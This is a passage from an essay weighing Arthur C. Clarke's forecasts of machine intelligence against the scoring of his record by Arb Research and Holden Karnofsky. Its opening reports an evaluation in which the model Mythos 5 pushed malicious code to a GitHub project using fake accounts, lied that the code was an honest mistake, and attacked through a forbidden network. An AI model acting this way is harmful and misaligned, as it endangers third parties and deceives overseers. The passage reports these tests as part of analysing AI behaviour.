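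XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After the permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 decided that the target used software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and chose a project there without properly checking the connection. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put it back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the institute found no actual harm.

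Some of the exercises contained contradictory orders, as HAL's mission did. The instructions mistakenly barred the model from the network it needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with this error, Mythos 5 tried to attack through the forbidden network.

Ignorance did not fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

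The evidence shows no sign of malice, so Clarke was right that a dangerous machine need not hate anyone. But Mythos 5 was very capable and also the most aggressive model in the comparison, so greater ability had not made it more cooperative. The newer models behaved far better. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, which would make the cooperation the engineers' doing. The institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test, in which case they may not have been cooperating at all. Neither explanation shows intelligence producing cooperation by itself, as Clarke's rule requires. One incident with the safeguards off is little evidence of how often machines behave this way in ordinary use, but it is enough to show that his rule can't be relied on.

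### From "just below our horizon" to 2001

The *Playboy* essay appeared in December 1968, eight months after the film. Clarke mentions a chess match in progress between computers in California and Moscow, both playing very badly. He still predicts, correctly, that a computer will become world champion and that the diehards will reply that chess doesn't involve real thinking.

Clarke takes the essay's main idea from Good. He says that once machines become intelligent they will improve themselves, and that each generation of computers may last only a few months, so the "merely intelligent machine" will soon give way to the ultra-intelligent one. His 1962 chart had allowed eighty years for that step. The essay drops that gap, though it gives no year and places such machines "just below our horizon".

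He also explains why robots should come later than artificial intelligence, which the chart did not. Handymen, gardeners and construction workers would keep their jobs longest, he argues, because no two of their tasks are the same and the work calls for dexterity and alertness more than data-processing. So the order of those two entries was probably not luck. Clarke also expected specially bred apes to compete for the same jobs, which weakens the forecast a little.

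Clarke gave his boldest date in 1970, in an article for the California Institute of Technology's magazine on what life might be like in 2001. He named two developments that would make any discussion of the future meaningless: contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and the arrival of ultra-intelligent machines. He wrote of both that "nobody knows when", but a few lines later he wrote that the machines "will probably happen by the year 2001".

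That forecast gave a specific date, and it was badly wrong. In 2001 no machine could hold a sensible conversation, and even in December 2026 none surpasses every expert at all intellectual work. Clarke may have chosen the year more to fit the article's theme and the film than from any calculation. *Life* magazine reported similar optimism from Minsky that same year, quoting him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

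Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Arthur C. Clarke Predicted the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates Clarke's NOVA television interview to 1978, when research money was short and early promises had gone unmet. He compared the doubts about thinking machines with the doubts about space travel in his youth. In the clip published by NOVA, he says that people "will one day be able to design systems that can go on improving themselves", and that these could become more intelligent than their creators. "One day" is much vaguer than his earlier "probably by 2001". He may have become more cautious, but he did not withdraw the earlier date, and a 90-second interview is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

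### Second thoughts, and 2020

Clarke's plainest admission came in the 1999 postscript, where he wrote that building a computer with anything like HAL's abilities had proved "far more difficult than any of the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence imagined", and that some of their predictions made "embarrassing reading". He was one of those enthusiasts, although his use of "their" excludes him, and his own forecast was for 2001, still two years away.

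In 2001 Clarke published a new set of dates in *Reader's Digest*, which Flashbak reprints. He began by admitting that he had been wrong in 1971 to forecast a Mars landing in 1994, but he did not mention the ultra-intelligent machines that were due in 2001. He listed 2020 as the year AI would reach human level, and from then on the Earth would have "two intelligent species". He said only that he believed the events on the list "could happen", a weaker commitment than the one he had made in 1970.

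GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, could write a plausible news story or a passable poem and pick up a new task from a few examples. It could also produce fluent nonsense. When the programmer Kevin Lacker asked it how many eyes his foot had, it answered two. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", published that September, reported that GPT-3 got 44 per cent of the answers right on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and the paper estimated that specialists would score about 90. In November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. No person could do this, but predicting protein shapes was all the system could do.

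Artificial intelligence had not reached human level in 2020. Machines have since passed most people at a great deal of intellectual work, but they do not yet match a capable person at every kind. Clarke's 2020 prediction will be a near miss if they do so within a few years, and it is by far the most accurate of his dates for a machine with general ability.

The rest of Clarke's list makes it hard to credit this to a method. He predicted that a new source of nuclear energy would go on sale in 2002, the last coal mine would close in 2006 and the world's currencies would be abolished in 2016. He also predicted that a "Braincap" would feed experiences straight into the brain by 2025, but nobody has built one.

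Clarke's well-known statements include no later date for machine intelligence. In a video recorded for his ninetieth birthday, in December 2007, he made three wishes: evidence of extraterrestrial life, an end to dependence on oil, and peace in Sri Lanka, where he lived. He died in Colombo the following March.

### Did evidence move the dates?

| Statement | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
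| 1962 chart | Artificial intelligence | about 2000 |
| 1962 chart | Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 |
| 1964 broadcast | Machines begin to think | about 1990 |
| 1968 film and novel | HAL | 1992 or 1997 |
| 1970 article | Ultra-intelligent machines | probably by 2001 |
| 1978 interview | Machines that improve themselves | "one day" |
| 2001 chronology | Human-level AI | 2020 |

The largest change is between 1962 and 1970, when Clarke moved his date for superior machines 79 years earlier. Computers had become faster, but progress in making them intelligent was mixed at best, and the American government had just given up on machine translation. The new influence on Clarke was Good's argument, which gave him a sound reason to shorten the gap between a machine as clever as a person and a cleverer one, but no reason to expect the first machine any sooner.

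The move to 2020 looks more like a response to evidence, because HAL had not appeared by 2001. But a forecaster who has missed one date can always choose another that is comfortably far off. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of human-level AI in 2012, more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing, and Clarke's new date was 19 years away. He gave no reason for choosing 2020, and he had reprinted the chart with its 2080 entry only two years earlier.

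Clarke had also dropped his most important conclusion from 1970, that once such machines arrive "all bets are off". In his 2001 list, the second intelligent species appears in 2020 and then hardly affects anything. Work disappears in 2040 because of a machine that can make any object out of dirt, and human explorers set off for the stars in 2095.

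## How later commentators judged Clarke's record

Most people who judge whether Clarke was a prophet rely on a few examples. The only systematic count is from 2022, when the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, asked for the study. He argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often replied that nobody can forecast that far ahead. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, used the results to answer them, so he had a stake in the outcome. He says he found the three names by searching for "Big Three" and did not try other writers.

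### How Arb counted

Arb gathered 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its researchers and contractors searched these texts for predictions. They marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

Most of the predictions had no date. Arb set a deadline for each of these using the average time span of the author's dated predictions, which was 37 years for Clarke. Arb treated *Profiles of the Future* as written in 1960, so the deadline for an undated prediction in it was 1997.

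Karnofsky reports four sets of figures for predictions Clarke made at least thirty years ahead. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same counts.

| Class | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, ignoring ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 129 | 148 | 48 | 46.57% | 39.7% |
| Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 50.90% | 43.4% |
| Difficult (4 or 5) | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58.33% | 50.0% |
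| Difficult, technology, dated | 6 | 5 | 2 | 54.55% | 46.2% |

The success rate depends on how ambiguous predictions are counted. Karnofsky leaves them out and divides the 129 successes by the 277 clear verdicts, which gives 46.57 per cent. Counting them as failures raises the total to 325 and lowers the rate to 39.7 per cent.

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". It puts Clarke's strict technical accuracy at 48 per cent, which is below Karnofsky's 50.90 because the strict rule doesn't count near misses as right. The same rule applied to Karnofsky's counts gives 43.4 per cent, so the remaining difference must come from which predictions each count includes or from later changes to the data. Arb paid readers five dollars for every cell they corrected.

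The report also counts 0.8 impressive predictions by Clarke for each embarrassing one. The spreadsheet scores each prediction by multiplying its correctness (1 if right, 0.5 for a near miss) by a fifth of its difficulty and by the base-10 logarithm of the number of years ahead it was made. Predictions about economics or culture score less. A score above about 0.5 counts as impressive, while a wrong prediction of difficulty 1 or 2 counts as embarrassing. The threshold for impressive is low enough to include a 1986 forecast that cars of 2019 could refuse to start for a drunk driver. That forecast has difficulty 2, which means experts already agreed on it, but it scores 1 × 0.4 × 1.52, or 0.61.

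### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky judged Clarke "pretty solid overall" and ranked him well above Heinlein, who got 32 per cent right. He ranked Asimov above Clarke, even though Asimov's 44 per cent was slightly lower, because Asimov's successes struck him as bolder. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would read documents and books on their telephone screens. Many of Clarke's successes amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting, and many of the others concerned details of rocketry.

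Karnofsky admits that no benchmark exists for how many predictions a good forecaster should get right. His nearest comparison is *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper found it to be about 45 per cent accurate, and Clarke did about as well. But these rates cover predictions about everything from rocket fuel to tennis racquets, and Clarke's success with satellites is little evidence that he understood minds.

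### What the spreadsheet contains

Well over half of the predictions in Arb's file on Clarke come from one book, *July 20, 2019* (1986), which imagines life on the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. It came out under Clarke's name, but writers from the magazine *Omni* contributed to it, so some of the predictions Arb scored were probably other people's. The book also contains invented scenes, so the study included some fiction after all. One made-up personal advertisement mentions a pregnant husband and genital implants. Arb scored those as two failed predictions and the use of such advertisements to find casual sex as a successful one.

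Another problem is that Clarke kept revising *Profiles of the Future*, which makes its predictions hard to date. In one passage he says that a simple projection of speed records would have had people travelling at 100,000 miles an hour before 1970, "which we didn't", so he must have written it after 1970. Arb nevertheless credits him with correctly predicting, fifty years ahead, that nobody would reach the speed of light by 2010.

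The strictest class in the table should be the best test, but it has only thirteen predictions. Six were judged successes, including the prediction that insulin pumps implanted under diabetics' skin would be as common as pacemakers. Nearly all diabetics who use a pump wear it outside the body. Counting that prediction as a failure would cut Clarke's success rate in this class from 55 to 45 per cent. Two of the thirteen predictions concern machine intelligence, and neither was judged a success.

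### The rows on machine intelligence

Arb classed fourteen of Clarke's predictions as being about AI. Five are right, three are near misses and six are wrong. By Karnofsky's method that is an accuracy of 45 per cent, almost the same as for Clarke's predictions as a whole.

| Prediction | Book | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful mechanical brains could be small | 1962 | 1997 | Right |
| Thinking machines may be grown, not built | 1962 | 1997 | Right |
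| Computers will build their own circuits to reach a goal | 1962 | 1997 | Right |
| Machines pass human thought once computers design computers | 1962 | 2010 | Wrong |
| Only unintelligent machines can be malevolent | 1962 | 1997 | Wrong |
| A machine can pass for its owner on the telephone | 1962 | 1997 | Wrong |
| Machines turn speech into text | 1986 | 2019 | Right |
| People should start worrying about machines' values | 1986 | 2019 | Right |
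| AI shows the beginnings of human-level ability | 1986 | 2019 | Near miss |
| Software criticises a writer's prose | 1986 | 2019 | Near miss |
| Programs improvise like the jazz greats | 1986 | 2019 | Near miss |
| Computers program computers, and programmers retrain | 1986 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Computers become sentient by 1990 | 1986 | 2019 | Wrong |
| The military leads the development of AI | 1986 | 2019 | Wrong |

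Some of these verdicts depend on dates that Clarke did not choose. He wrote that machines impersonating people might be part of social life "a century from now", or about 2060, but Arb marked him wrong as of 1997. Criminals have since used cloned voices to trick bank staff into transferring money, decades sooner than Clarke expected, and Arb's note on the prediction links to a report of one such theft.

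Other predictions have looked more accurate since 2022. Language models now write a great deal of software, and anyone can use a program to generate a passable jazz track in under a minute. The predictions, which Clarke may not have written himself, were still wrong about 2019, but by years rather than decades.

Arb was generous elsewhere. It took both the remark about machines' values and the failed prediction about the military from one sentence on military robots, which its own scorer called "almost too vague to mean anything". Two more rows come from one joke, in which the author's word processor complains that he has used a phrase before and he replies, "Shut up, Hal, or I'll reprogram you."

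The two rows on growing and self-wiring machines deserve more attention than their middling difficulty rating suggests. Clarke imagined computers that would start simple, be given a goal and search for it by "constructing their own circuits, perhaps by growing networks". Arb labels this machine learning. Clarke probably meant something more literal, such as the metal threads that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask had been growing in chemical solutions since the 1950s. Even so, he saw that engineers might set a goal and let the machine find its own wiring. Clarke had therefore described a forerunner of HAL's grown brain in his nonfiction.

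Arb's verdict against Clarke's claim about malevolence is stronger than its evidence supports. Arb cites a collection of AI systems that followed the letter of their instructions in ways their designers did not intend. Most of those systems were not very intelligent, so they provide little evidence about whether more intelligent machines behave better.

The fourteen rows' omissions matter more: the dates for machine intelligence in the 1962 chart, the 1964 claim that machines would out-think their makers, and the prediction of ultra-intelligent machines by 2001. The only dated forecast of general ability in the rows is from 1986 and has AI "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019. Near miss is a fair verdict, since the best language model of that year, GPT-2, could write a few coherent paragraphs and not much else. The forecast also makes the 2020 date that Clarke gave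 in 2001 look less like a fresh calculation, because a book under his name had already suggested almost the same year. That book took its date from a Moon landing anniversary.

### Objections from readers

Karnofsky also posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, where readers disputed individual scores. A commenter called simon objected that Arb had credited Heinlein with foreseeing autopilots, when Heinlein had described one giant electronic brain controlling all aircraft. Arb's data collector agreed and changed the verdict to ambiguous, though simon thought it should be a plain miss. The two never settled whether Heinlein's line that interplanetary travel is "yours when you pay for it" referred to ticket prices or to government budgets.

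Arb split Clarke's 1964 remark about doing business from Tahiti or Bali into two predictions. It marked international mobile calls right for 2014 and remote work wrong for 2000, fourteen years before the date Clarke gave. Karnofsky lists the passage as a success and disagrees with Arb's decision to lower its difficulty from 4 to 3.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much such judgments vary. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract predictions from an Asimov article and score them on Arb's scale. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, three received a different score, even after Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together. The sample is tiny and does not include Clarke, but if careful scorers can disagree on three predictions in ten, the two-point gap between Clarke and Asimov is too small to show which of them predicted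 better.

Another LessWrong reader, Chris-Lons, raised the problem of selection. Writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may never have become classics, in which case the Big Three were chosen partly for being right. Karnofsky defends the choice by arguing that the three are famous for entertaining fiction, not accurate forecasts. This defence is weak for Clarke because, from early on, his reputation rested on his 1945 proposal for communications satellites, which Arb's file lists as a success.

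### A harsher view of futurists

Spicer notes that this kind of scoring is controversial and points to a much harsher analysis by the programmer Dan Luu. Luu assessed the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. Luu's main list does not include Clarke.

Kurzweil's case shows how much such numbers depend on the method. His admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy. Karnofsky cites a 2013 project that checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about as many true as false. A follow-up on his predictions for 2019 found almost three times as many false as true. These assessments used different lists and standards, so the percentages alone can't establish whether Kurzweil is worth listening to.

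Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. He argues that bad forecasters apply a few big ideas to subjects they know only superficially and don't study their own mistakes, while better ones know their field in depth. Clarke partly fits this pattern. Arb marks ten of his predictions about rockets, where he had expertise, as right, four as wrong and one as a near miss. On the Moon and Mars, Arb marks three right and ten wrong. Clarke knew what rockets could do but misjudged how soon governments would pay for crewed missions.

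Clarke learned about computing mostly second-hand, from people such as Wiener, von Neumann and Good. Luu's theory would predict a worse record on computing than on rockets, and at 45 per cent his computing record is clearly worse. But more expertise might not have made his dates more accurate. Minsky knew far more about AI than Clarke did and was at least as optimistic in the 1960s about when it would arrive.

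### Reviewers and the 1964 clip

Individual critics have mostly judged Clarke on the parts of his record that interested them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in 2016 that Clarke was too keen on physical technology and gave too little detail about AI. The first complaint is fair, since Arb found three sweeping predictions about hovercraft in *Profiles of the Future*, all wrong. The second is also fair by the standards of someone who builds neural networks, but Karpathy overlooks Clarke's remarks on machines that wire themselves, and few people outside the field had more to offer in 1962.

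Tim Radford, a former science editor of the *Guardian*, reviewed the 1999 edition for that newspaper and checked some of the chart's dates against what had happened, including the failed date for translating machines. He gave no dates for the boldest entries, artificial intelligence and machines that exceed human intelligence, so he tested Clarke on the entries that were easiest to check.

Journalists returned to the *Horizon* broadcast after chatbots became popular. Fortune quoted its passage on thinking machines in 2024, and other outlets have presented the clip as a list of things Clarke got right. Big Issue cites his suggestion that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on distant patients as an example of an "almost uncanny ability to peer through the fog". Arb marked the same idea in *Profiles of the Future* as wrong, commenting "Rare and dodgy". Surgeons in New York removed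 the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001, so Clarke was right that remote surgery was possible. But he also expected every hospital to be able to call on the best specialists this way, and that has not happened.

Admirers of the clip tend to skip the servant apes, the disappearing cities and the missed date for thinking machines.
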